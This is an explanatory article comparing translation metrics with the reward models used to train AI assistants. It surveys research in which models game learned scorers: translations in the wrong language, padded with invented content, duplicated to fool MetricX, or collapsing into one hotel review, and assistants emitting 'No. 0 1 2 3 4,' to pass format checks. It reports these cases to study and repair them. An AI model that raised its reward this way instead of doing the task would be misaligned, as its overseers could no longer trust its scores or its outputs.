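# How translation quality metrics differ from the reward models used to train AI assistants

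## What translation metrics and reward models share, and four ways they differ

A translation metric is a function that scores machine translations. Developers use it to compare translation systems without paying someone to read every output. A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI assistant's response to a prompt. Companies that build assistants use these scores during training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Both metrics and reward models are usually based on human judgments. People rate or compare a limited number of texts, and a neural network learns from those judgments to score new texts.

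With both translation metrics and reward models, the score can go up while the text gets worse. Translation researchers have been building, criticizing and replacing automatic scores for more than two decades, so their experience seems like a natural guide to what can go wrong with assistants. How useful it is depends on how similar metrics and reward models are.

### How a translation metric is built

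*UniTE* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts metrics by what they judge a translation against. Some use only a reference, which is a trusted translation of the same text. BLEU, in wide use since 2002, is one of these, and it counts the words and short phrases that the translation shares with the reference. Other metrics use both the reference and the source (the original text). A third kind uses only the source. Translation researchers call this quality estimation, or QE, and it is the only one of the three that works on new text that has no reference.

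*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a learned metric that has become one of the most widely adopted in the field. A pretrained multilingual language model encodes the source, the translation and the reference, and a pooling step reduces each text to a single vector. The metric then multiplies the translation's vector element by element with the source's and with the reference's, and takes the absolute difference for each pair. A small network receives these results, along with the translation's and the reference's own vectors, and outputs one number. Rei and colleagues left out the source's own vector because adding it had a negligible benefit and their intuition was that the most important information comes from the reference.

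The training data are human ratings. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the available ratings come from direct assessment, in which an annotator scores each translation from 0 to 100. Fewer come from professional translators who mark individual errors under a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics).

Training pushes the network's score p towards the human rating q, with the squared error (p − q)² as the loss for each translation. Suppose annotators rated two translations of the same sentence 80 and 75, or 0.80 and 0.75 after rescaling. If the metric gives the better one 0.70 and the other 0.72, the losses are (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.01 and (0.72 − 0.75)² = 0.0009. Squared error depends only on how far each score is from its rating, so both losses are small even though the metric has put the two translations in the wrong order.

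### How a reward model is built

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, usually without a reference response to compare against. It therefore has the same form as a quality estimation (QE) metric, with the prompt in place of the source text.

A reward model's training data are usually choices instead of ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early family of OpenAI assistant models. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

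The training data doesn't include a target score for each response, so training needs a rule that turns the network's scores into predicted choices. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, is one such rule. If the preferred response scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the predicted probability of that preference is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability.

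If the preferred response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores are swapped, that probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. A reward of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a COMET score of 0.80 is supposed to match a human rating of 80. The InstructGPT team had to set a zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged 0.

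The loss does not separate the two fields. In 2020, Rei and colleagues trained a variant of COMET on pairs of better and worse translations. It beat both of their rating-based variants on seven of eight language pairs out of English, though the test also used pairs of translations, which favoured it. *RIVAL* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for translation, starts from the Bradley–Terry formula.

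*ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) describes the translation metric that most fully adopts reward-model training. Tan and Monz formed pairs from ordinary human ratings and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a margin, so that translations with very different ratings had to receive very different scores. They used pairs because ratings are noisy. Even expert annotators agree only modestly, with rank correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.45, and a network trained to predict the ratings directly learns the inconsistency along with the quality. At first the scores grew without limit, partly, they thought, because competing translations often differ only by an omission or a punctuation mark. They therefore added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3. The resulting metric beat a rating-based COMET built on the same pretrained network by a modest 2.6 percentage points at ranking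 whole systems and 0.9 at ranking individual translations.

Reward models can also resemble translation metrics. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) lists regression among the ways to train a reward model, and it counts general language models prompted to act as judges as reward models.

### Choosing with a score and training on it

The lighter use of a score is selection. In best-of-n selection, a model produces n outputs for one input and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) did this with translation metrics and 100 candidates per sentence. A QE metric can score the candidates directly. A reference-based metric can't, because a new sentence has no reference. The workaround is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which scores each candidate against every other candidate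 as if the other were the reference, then keeps the one with the best average score. With 100 candidates, this takes on the order of 10,000 metric evaluations, compared with 100 for QE.

Training relies on the scorer more heavily than selection, which leaves the text-generating model unchanged. In training, the model, which researchers call the policy, produces an output, the scorer returns a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. Ramos and colleagues also trained translation systems this way, with COMET or its QE version supplying the reward. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

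Translation metrics and reward models are both subject to Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Overoptimization means optimizing a score past the point where true quality begins to fall. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) similarly defines it as a regime in which raising the proxy reward, the learned stand-in for human judgment, lowers the true reward.

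By that standard, it isn't enough for quality to rise less than the score. Suppose a scorer's output is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. By Gao and colleagues' formula, an output that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point above average in expected quality, so half of the apparent gain is noise. But expected quality still rises whenever the score does, however strong the optimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human judges, quality rose and then fell. Either the noise in their scorers was less well-behaved than in this example, or the optimization had reached outputs that the scorers systematically overrated.

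Raising the score through such a flaw, without doing the task better, is called reward hacking. Better engineering can make it rarer, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts a theoretical result that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable.

### The case for treating them as one problem

Sebastian Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) that metrics and reward models are similar. He observes that both judge the quality of generated text and that their builders face the same decisions about inputs, raters and tests. Both also pick up spurious correlations. He complains that the two research communities hardly read each other's work.

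To measure this, he collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and looked at what they cited. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own field. He sorted the cited papers with a crude keyword test. A paper counted as metrics research if "metric" appeared in its title or abstract, and as reward-model research if "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" did. Gehrmann chose the words to avoid false matches, even if they missed real ones, and he asks readers to treat the exact percentages with caution. The trends held when he cut the sample to 100 or 200 papers.

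His history of the split is mostly persuasive. He says that the InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation, and he overstates his case by adding that it contains no evaluation of its reward model. The paper includes a brief evaluation, in which the reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers inside it.

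Gehrmann also ran two small experiments. One used the translation portion of M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of reward models. Gureja and colleagues had built this portion from sources with five translations each, which human translators had scored from 1 to 6. For the hard pairs, they excluded the best and worst translations and drew two of the remaining three with scores that were similar but at least half a point apart. The task is to pick the translation that the humans scored higher, and there are 100 hard pairs per language direction. Gureja and colleagues had tested only reward models. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a 2022 QE metric with 550 million parameters, and compared it with GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, two much larger general language models acting as judges. The table gives the percentage correct for each, along with two other scorers from the original benchmark.

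| Scorer | Kind | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | QE metric | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Prompted judge | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted judge | 57.5 | 66 | 52 | 85 |
| Eurus RM 7B | Trained reward model | 59 | 61 | 74 | 82 |

Only the English-to-Chinese results support Gehrmann, and it is striking that such a small, old metric scored highest. But with 100 pairs, its lead of 86 to 80 could be due to chance, and Gemma 2 9B scored just one point lower than the metric. The metric does badly on translations into English, where it ties or trails both of Gehrmann's comparison models in each direction. Averaged over all four directions, it scores 68, while each of those models scores about 72.

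GPT-4o and Aya Expanse are general models prompted to act as judges, while Eurus RM 7B is a reward model in the narrower sense, trained for scoring. It averages 69, almost the same as CometKiwi. The experiment therefore supports only the limited claim that a specialized metric can sometimes match much larger general scorers at evaluating translations.

The other experiment tested summaries instead of translations. SEAHORSE is a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave language models the raters' own instructions and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its article. The best model reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human answers, while a dedicated metric trained on SEAHORSE data reached 0.59. The dedicated metric had the advantage of learning from the same pool of raters, including their habits, and Gehrmann acknowledges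 that quirks in the annotation may explain part of the gap. He also cites a study with a similar setup in which the language models did better.

Even Gehrmann does not consider metrics and reward models interchangeable. A metric tends to measure one aspect of quality, under a definition that other organizations can share, so that scores are comparable across laboratories. A reward model has to score responses to whatever users ask for, and it must account for more than quality, such as whether the assistant rightly refused a request or whether a reply was toxic. Those judgments depend on the product and the company's policies, so a reward model that encodes one company's policies won't transfer well to another. Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks can compare such models at all. He wants the two fields to exchange methods but stay separate.

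### Four differences to test

The difference in breadth is hard to study with experiments. Four narrower differences are easier to study, and each could make a lesson from translation too optimistic or too pessimistic about assistant training. A lesson is too optimistic if it predicts fewer failures than occur, or failures that are easier to fix, and too pessimistic if it predicts more failures than occur.

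The source text constrains what a translation can say. Anyone who reads both languages can spot a missing clause or an invented name, and a QE metric uses the same two texts. "Write a story about a wise frog", one of the InstructGPT paper's sample prompts, constrains the response far less, and a medical question rarely contains the facts needed to check the advice given in reply. The translation record may therefore look reassuring because translation errors are easier to detect. The opposite argument starts from Tan and Monz's remark that translations differ only slightly, whereas assistant responses often differ a great deal. In the noise example above, the share of a score gain that reflects real improvement equals the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. When the candidates are nearly equal in quality, that share is small and selection mostly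 rewards noise. Assistants might therefore improve more than translations do with an equally noisy scorer, which would make the translation record too pessimistic a guide to assistants.

References, trusted answers that a scorer can compare output against, are common in translation and unusual in assistant training. Gehrmann reports that scoring without references has improved a good deal but still lags behind scoring with them, so good results with reference-based metrics may overstate how well reward models without references will work. But references can also cause errors. A word-matching metric such as BLEU penalizes a good translation for being worded differently from the reference, and Ramos and colleagues warn that a reference-based reward can pass on the faults of a poor reference. A reward model without references avoids these particular problems.

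The best translation metrics learn from experts who mark what is wrong and how badly. A preference between two responses carries much less information, because it doesn't show whether the rejected response was false, rude or just shorter. This gives a reward model more room to learn to favor length or a confident tone, so evidence from translation would again understate the risk. But most metrics are trained on archived direct assessments rather than expert error marking, so many translation failures come from scorers without that advantage. Assistant developers can also collect new comparisons on their current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, as OpenAI did to some extent for InstructGPT. A downloaded metric stays fixed while someone optimizes against it, so its failures may exaggerate what happens when people keep correcting the scorer.

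Finally, translation systems have usually faced weaker optimization. Long reinforcement learning can reach outputs that picking the best of 100 candidates can't, because the original system would almost never produce them. If translation experiments stop before quality starts to fall, their good results aren't evidence that it wouldn't have fallen with more optimization. More human data may not help much, either. In Aouad and colleagues' analysis, the achievable gain grows at best with roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 22%. However, InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters, more than ten times as many as CometKiwi, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally led to better true quality after optimization. OpenAI also penalized the InstructGPT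 policy for drifting from its starting point, which is usually measured by KL divergence. A translation system optimized against a small metric without such a penalty may therefore fail sooner than an assistant would.

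## Training translators on reference-free scores, where the source exposes the error

A quality estimation (QE) metric needs no reference, so developers can use it to train a translation system on untranslated sentences. This helps with languages that have little translated text, and it is the closest translation research comes to training an assistant with a reward model. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried this with neural QE metrics and found that, in most of the settings tested, the reward kept rising after the translations had started to get worse.

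### Keeping the best of eight

He et al. used a method called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which trains a translation system on its own best-of-n outputs. In each round, the system samples eight translations for each of 1,024 source sentences. The QE metric scores all eight, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example. The system then trains on these 1,024 examples as if they were human translations, and the next round samples from the updated system.

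They ran the loop on two systems, after training both on ordinary translated text. LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, went through 10 rounds, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model, went through 20. They used each of three QE metrics as the reward. COMET-QE-DA was trained on direct assessments, COMET-QE-MQM is the same network with further training on experts' error marks, and UniTE-MUP is a version of UniTE that He and colleagues ran without references. They tested one group of well-resourced languages (English paired with German and Chinese) and one group of poorly resourced languages (Ukrainian paired with English and Czech). The three metrics, two systems and two language groups gave 12 settings.

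The reward, COMET-QE-DA, can score wrong translations above correct ones. For one Chinese heading, it gave the correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", a score of 2.84. A version that continued with five pieces of advice absent from the source, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A German version scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English.

The German version is easy to explain because the metric's input is the source and the translation, neither of which specifies the language the user wanted. The line is a reasonable translation into German. The result for the overlong version is harder to justify, since the metric's input included the source and the translation, yet it still scored the version with invented content higher.

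Outputs like these were rare at first, but RAFT multiplies them. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a flaw that always gets the top score, and suppose the system reproduces flaws as often as its latest training examples contain them. At least one of eight candidates will have the flaw 0.8% of the time, and so will the same share of selected examples. That share rises to 6% after the next round, then 40%, then 98%. Real training is slower because the system doesn't fully learn each round's examples, but He and colleagues saw the same general pattern, with errors of length and language staying uncommon through the early and middle rounds and then surging.

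They measured the damage with two learned metrics that use references, COMET and Google's BLEURT. They also reported chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference. The table shows NLLB's averages on the low-resource languages, where the collapse was worst. RAFT+ is the repaired version of the method.

| Training of NLLB | Reward | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
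| Before RAFT | none | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| RAFT | COMET-QE-DA | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| RAFT | COMET-QE-MQM | 73.9 | 51.9 | 33.0 |
| RAFT | UniTE-MUP | 73.5 | 39.4 | – |
| RAFT+ | COMET-QE-DA | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |
| RAFT+ | COMET-QE-MQM | 78.6 | 65.6 | 48.8 |
| RAFT+ | UniTE-MUP | 78.9 | 65.8 | – |

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, the average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while the average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. A developer who looked only at COMET would have concluded that training had worked. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found many in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET missed this because it resembles the QE metric that supplied the reward. For Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose much more, from 57.3 to 73.8, even though BLEURT dropped from 43.4 to 30.1. The same model learned English to Ukrainian at the same time, and its scores for that pair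 improved on both metrics.

BLEURT is also a trained network with weaknesses of its own, so its scores alone wouldn't be conclusive. The chrF scores fell by almost half, and they are more convincing here because they don't come from a trained model.

The COMET-QE-MQM row shows that training a metric on expert error marks didn't prevent overoptimization here, although BLEURT fell less than it did with the other two metrics. With LLaMA on the same languages, COMET-QE-MQM was a worse reward than COMET-QE-DA. It raised BLEURT from 58.6 to 61.5 and slightly lowered chrF, while COMET-QE-DA raised BLEURT to 69.6. On the well-resourced languages, COMET-QE-MQM was the better of the two. One plausible reason for the mixed results is that professional annotators mark the output of working translation systems, so a metric trained on their marks learns little about errors they rarely see, such as a German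 sentence submitted as English.

LLaMA gained 11 points with COMET-QE-DA without any repair, so collapse was common but not inevitable. He et al. guess that whether collapse occurs depends on the languages, the metric and the system's initial quality.

### A length rule and a language rule

After reading the flawed outputs, He and colleagues sorted the most frequent errors into two groups, translations of the wrong length and those in the wrong language. Their fix, RAFT+, checks for both. It tests whether the ratio of translation length to source length falls within an allowed range, and it uses an off-the-shelf language identifier to check the language. If a candidate fails either check, RAFT+ subtracts an infinite penalty from its reward, so it can't be selected.

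They set the interval for each language pair to cover the most common half of the length ratios in the translated text used earlier in training. An interval this strict would reject many good human translations, but the method has eight candidates to choose from, so it can discard some good ones without much harm.

With the two rules, training improved translation instead of making it collapse. NLLB's BLEURT score on the poorly resourced languages rose 6.6 points to 65.9, based on He and colleagues' unrounded figures, and chrF also rose. The reward rose more slowly than before, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT went up. LLaMA trained with RAFT+ on about 10,000 untranslated sentences did better than LLaMA trained on up to three million additional sentence pairs, although those pairs were matched automatically from Wikipedia and may have been poor.

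Some failures got past both rules. A translation that names the wrong whisky or drops the word "not" is still about the right length and in the right language. He and colleagues say that hallucinations (fluent content with no basis in the source) are hard to identify and remain unsolved. One of their results may illustrate this. With UniTE-MUP as the reward, NLLB's BLEURT score on the well-resourced languages fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rules and to 60.5 with them, which He and colleagues blame on errors unrelated to length or language. The language rule also depends on the language identifier, which is unreliable for the rarest languages. Minimum risk training, a different algorithm they tried, overoptimized too, and the penalty didn't make it stable.

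Because the QE metrics and the evaluation metrics were trained on overlapping collections of human ratings, He and colleagues also ran a preference study. Professional translators compared LLaMA's output before and after RAFT+ and judged the RAFT+ translation at least as good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. These figures include ties, probably many of them, since LLaMA's BLEURT score rose by at most 0.7 points for translation into Chinese. The study makes it unlikely that the repaired training did much harm in those two directions, but it didn't cover Ukrainian or Czech, where the largest gains and the worst collapses occurred.

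### The same holes in a better metric

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to think that the problem in the whisky example persists, even though QE metrics have improved since the ones He and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues used Google's MetricX-24, which they describe as the state of the art in QE at the 2024 evaluation of translation metrics. It scores a translation from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

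One of their examples is a French sentence about workers who need their superiors' approval, to be translated into German. Three bad outputs got almost perfect scores: an Italian translation (−0.35), a French paraphrase (−0.37), and a German translation that added a detail about workers not altering their instructions (−0.29). Another example is an English sentence about a doorbell company, to be translated into Chinese. An English paraphrase scored −0.66, well above a Japanese translation at −3.59. Liu and colleagues also report that a verbatim copy of the source can get a perfect score. They don't give MetricX's score for a correct translation in their examples, so the examples show that bad outputs score well but, unlike the whisky case, not that they score better than good ones.

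MetricX-24 can score a translation with or without a reference, and when there is one, it is added to the same input text. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exploited this by writing its translation twice in every output. The second copy sat where a reference would have been, so the metric compared the translation with itself and scored it as an excellent match. Larger models, with about eight billion parameters, did not do this.

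Liu and colleagues then built a reward with these flaws in mind, and called the resulting training method WALAR. It starts with a language identifier. An output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst MetricX score. Any other output gets

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F(x, y′)

where x is the source, y is the translation and F measures word alignment. To calculate F, a multilingual network finds pairs of source and translation words with similar meanings in context. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, recall is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source, and F is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a source of 10 words has a 10-word translation and 9 of the words align. Precision, recall and F are all 0.9, which adds 18 to the reward. If the system pads the translation to 20 words with invented material, recall stays at 0.9 but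 precision drops to 0.45 and F to 0.6, which adds only 12. Padding now costs 6 points, much more than the differences between the MetricX scores above. Leaving words out lowers recall and costs points in the same way.

The alignment score made the reward favor translations that mixed two languages, because a source word copied into the translation aligns perfectly with itself. The language identifier often missed these translations, so Liu and colleagues added another tool that finds and masks passages in a second language. The y′ in the formula is the translation after this masking.

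They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The system produces eight translations of a sentence, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes above-average translations more probable and below-average ones less probable, whereas RAFT learns only from the highest-scoring translation. A small KL penalty discouraged drift from the starting model. The training data were 254,000 untranslated news sentences across 1,016 translation directions.

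Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, with different versions of the reward to see what each part contributed. The table gives the results, with spBLEU scores averaged over translation into and out of seven languages. spBLEU is a form of BLEU that splits text in every language into word pieces the same way. The human reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward for LLaMAX3-8B | Wrong language (%) | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU |
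|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7 | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX only | 92.4 | 40 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0 | 79 | 13.0 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4 | 65 | 19.5 |

Trained on MetricX alone, the model almost entirely stopped translating into the requested language. Adding the language check fixed that, but the resulting system still scored lower on spBLEU than the starting model. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to over-translation, but length can't be the full explanation, because the starting model's outputs were longer on average.

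The result of that comparison depends heavily on the metric. xCOMET, a learned metric that used references here, scored the version trained with only the language check slightly above the one trained with the full reward, 71.9 to 71.3. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20, spBLEU on their validation data rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while xCOMET and MetricX both got slightly worse. They trusted spBLEU, partly because it is a fixed counting rule and the model had been trained directly on a neural metric. That seems right, given what happened to COMET in the earlier experiments.

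The full WALAR method improved all three general language models that Liu and colleagues tested, across 1,414 translation directions. LLaMAX3 gained most, rising from 17.3 to 19.5 on spBLEU and from 65.0 to 71.3 on xCOMET. Its average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that judged the translations with access to a reference, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Qwen3-8B's gains were small, with spBLEU rising from 13.8 to 14.3. NLLB-200-1.3B, a much smaller translation model from 2022, still scored higher than all three on spBLEU, at 24.3.

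Native speakers from the university compared LLaMAX3's translations before and after training. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, rated the two equal in 34%, and preferred the original in 24%. The figures from English to Kannada were 51%, 39% and 10%. This is better evidence than He and colleagues' study because it separates wins from ties and tests languages with less data. But it covers only two of 1,414 translation directions and doesn't compare the full reward with the simpler versions. The reported improvement in using the right language is also not fully independent evidence, because the same tool measured it and helped supply the reward.

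*Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in training a translation model that reasons before it answers. When the researchers rewarded only COMET or CometKiwi scores, BLEU fell rapidly, and they describe the outputs as vague paraphrases or copied source words. Copying source words is a failure to translate, whereas a lower BLEU score alone could just reflect different wording. They fixed the problem by adding BLEU to the reward, but this requires reference translations of the training sentences.

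### Which open-ended requests allow the same checks

In all these experiments the scorer had the source as input, and reward hacking still happened. The source helped afterwards, when people had to work out what had gone wrong and stop it. It determines roughly how long the output should be and what it should contain, and the task determines the language. A programmer can therefore check length, content and language with a few lines of code or existing tools, and run those checks on millions of outputs without collecting more human ratings. People still had to read the bad outputs first to know which checks to write.

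If the whisky example were a conversation in which someone asked an assistant how to drink Red Label, the response with five pieces of advice might well be the best of the three, and the bare heading would be useless. The extra sentences are an error in translation only because the source doesn't contain them. An assistant's reward model may be right to prefer a longer answer, and no ratio of response length to prompt length separates useful detail from padding.

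Some of the translation checks also work for assistants. A program can test whether an assistant replied in the user's language or just repeated the question. These failures may also be less likely in assistant training, because a reward model receives the whole prompt, including any instruction about language, and the QE metrics never received that information. The translation record is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to how often assistants will fail this way.

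Users also set requirements that a program can test. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 of them from about 5,000 prompts, or 1.78 per prompt. Nearly a third required the response to contain certain text, 22% fixed the number of paragraphs and 18% specified how the response should begin. Only 7% set a word count. The prompts came from a collection with many such requirements, so ordinary conversations surely have fewer.

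These checks have the same form as the ones in translation but establish much less. A translation in the right language, of normal length and aligned word by word with its source is usually at least an attempt at the task, whereas a response can meet every stated requirement and contain no answer at all. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asked for an explanation, the model wrote one that three language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passes the check but which the judges rated 2.00.

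Yoon and colleagues then used such checks as the reward in GRPO training, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. On average, the rate at which responses met the requirements rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well they answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. These results rule out using the checks alone, but the comparison with translation isn't quite fair, because RAFT+ and WALAR combined their checks with a QE metric that still measured some of the translation's meaning. A fairer comparison would combine the checks with a preference-trained reward model.

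Yoon and colleagues propose a fix, CALIF, that is meant to supply some of what a source would. Before training, the starting model answers each request twice, once with the added requirements and once without. CALIF then measures the probability the starting model assigns to each answer as a response to the bare request, and these two values set a range. During training, a response inside the range earns a small bonus if it meets at least one of the requirements. A response below the range gets only the usual reward for meeting them. A response above it gets nothing, because when Yoon and colleagues rewarded probability without a ceiling, the model produced repetitive text. With CALIF, the quality rating held at 4.59 and 34.6% of responses met the requirements, which gave up more than half of the gain in meeting them.

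Like He and colleagues' length interval, the range comes from examples of normal output and catches unusual outputs. But CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers the request well, and a confident falsehood can be as probable as a true answer. CALIF compares the response with the model's own typical output, whereas the translation checks compare the output with a text that the model didn't write.

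Another approach is to break the request into checks. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) uses generated document-writing tasks in which each section has its own requirements. For an article on the ice hockey world championships, a program can verify that the history section is in German and uses the word "tournament" at least three times. A language model acting as judge decides whether the section traces the championships back to the first official tournament. Most of the reward depends on content questions like this, so a response that only satisfies the formatting requirements receives almost no reward, and Goldstein and colleagues found much less reward hacking than with formatting checks alone. But the judge is also a learned scorer. Its F1 score against human annotators was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a policy could still learn to exploit its errors.

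Requests that come with documents are closer to translation. If a user supplies a report and asks for a summary, or an assistant cites its sources, a program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the document and that a cited page exists. A learned scorer or a person still has to check whether the page supports the claim. In Gehrmann's summary experiment, even the dedicated metric agreed only moderately with human raters on such questions. For editing, transcription and converting data between formats, the input constrains the output at least as tightly, and the lesson from RAFT+ and WALAR should apply almost directly.

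Two rules turned an 18-point loss of BLEURT into a gain of more than 6 points. In assistant training, repairs this simple are least likely to work for requests for advice, explanation, argument or fiction, where the prompt contains little or nothing to compare the response with. Failures on these requests are also harder to notice. An English speaker who knows no Chinese can see that the whisky heading came back in German, but only someone who knows the tax rules can catch wrong advice about a deduction when it is written in good English and at a sensible length.

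## High scores for text that ignores its source or reference

In He and colleagues' experiments, even the bad outputs were usually related to the source. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a translation system using BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference, as the reward. When the system was given English news sentences to translate into German, its most common output was an unrelated hotel review, which it produced hundreds of times. BLEURT gave this review a high score regardless of the reference.

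BLEURT is the metric whose falling score revealed the damage in He and colleagues' experiments. Gehrmann uses it to illustrate a sensible path from metric to reward: researchers published it in 2020, compared it with human ratings in the field's annual evaluation, and then tried it as a training signal. Gehrmann also credits metrics that compare meaning instead of words with greatly reducing reward hacking. But Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a metric's agreement with human ratings does little to predict what happens when a system trains on it.

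### Minimum risk training

Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training, which adjusts a translation system to lower its expected loss:

R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) Δ(ŷ, y)

In this formula, x is a source sentence, y is its reference, ŷ is a candidate translation and θ is the system's weights. P is the probability the system assigns to the candidate. Δ is the candidate's loss, which falls as its metric score rises. The inner sum runs over every possible translation. There are too many to list, so Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates per sentence. They found these with beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps the most probable partial ones.

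Suppose three candidate translations have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and metric scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and let the loss be 1 minus the score. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.31. If training swaps the probabilities of the first and last candidates, the risk falls to 0.22. The update is the same whether the last candidate scored 0.9 because it was accurate or because the metric has a flaw.

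The systems were small Transformers that translated English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. They were first trained in the ordinary way on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs. Yan and colleagues then continued the training with one metric at a time and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

The comparison covered BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. BERTScore matches words by the similarity of their vectors in context. UniTE ran in two versions, one with only the reference and one with the source as well. BARTScore uses the probability that a text generator would produce one text when given another. It compared the output with the reference for translation into English, and with the source instead for translation out of English.

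### A hotel review and "Mallorca!"

The table shows the percentage change in each English-to-German score after minimum risk training. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric (%) | Change in BLEU (%) | Change in COMET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100 | −574 |
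| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100 | −435 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | +13.4 |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1 | −31.7 | +2.7 |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7 | −39.1 | −4.3 |

BLEURT rose only slightly more than COMET did when COMET was the reward, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no warning. The test set had 3,003 sentences. Two German outputs that differ by a single capital letter appeared 689 and 386 times, together about 36% of the total. Both praise a hotel's location and its obliging staff in awkward German, with a garbled word that means something like "help-helpful".

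Yan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every output is different. The maximum for 3,003 sentences is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, and the human translations reached it. The BLEURT-trained system scored 6.58, about the same as a system that produced only 96 different sentences, all equally often.

Training with BARTScore produced cruder outputs. From German to English, the two most common were "Mallorca!" repeated 18 times and 12 times, which together made up 9% of the test set translations, and BLEU fell by 99.7%. The other metrics fell in all six translation directions, so BARTScore failed both when it used a reference and when it used a source.

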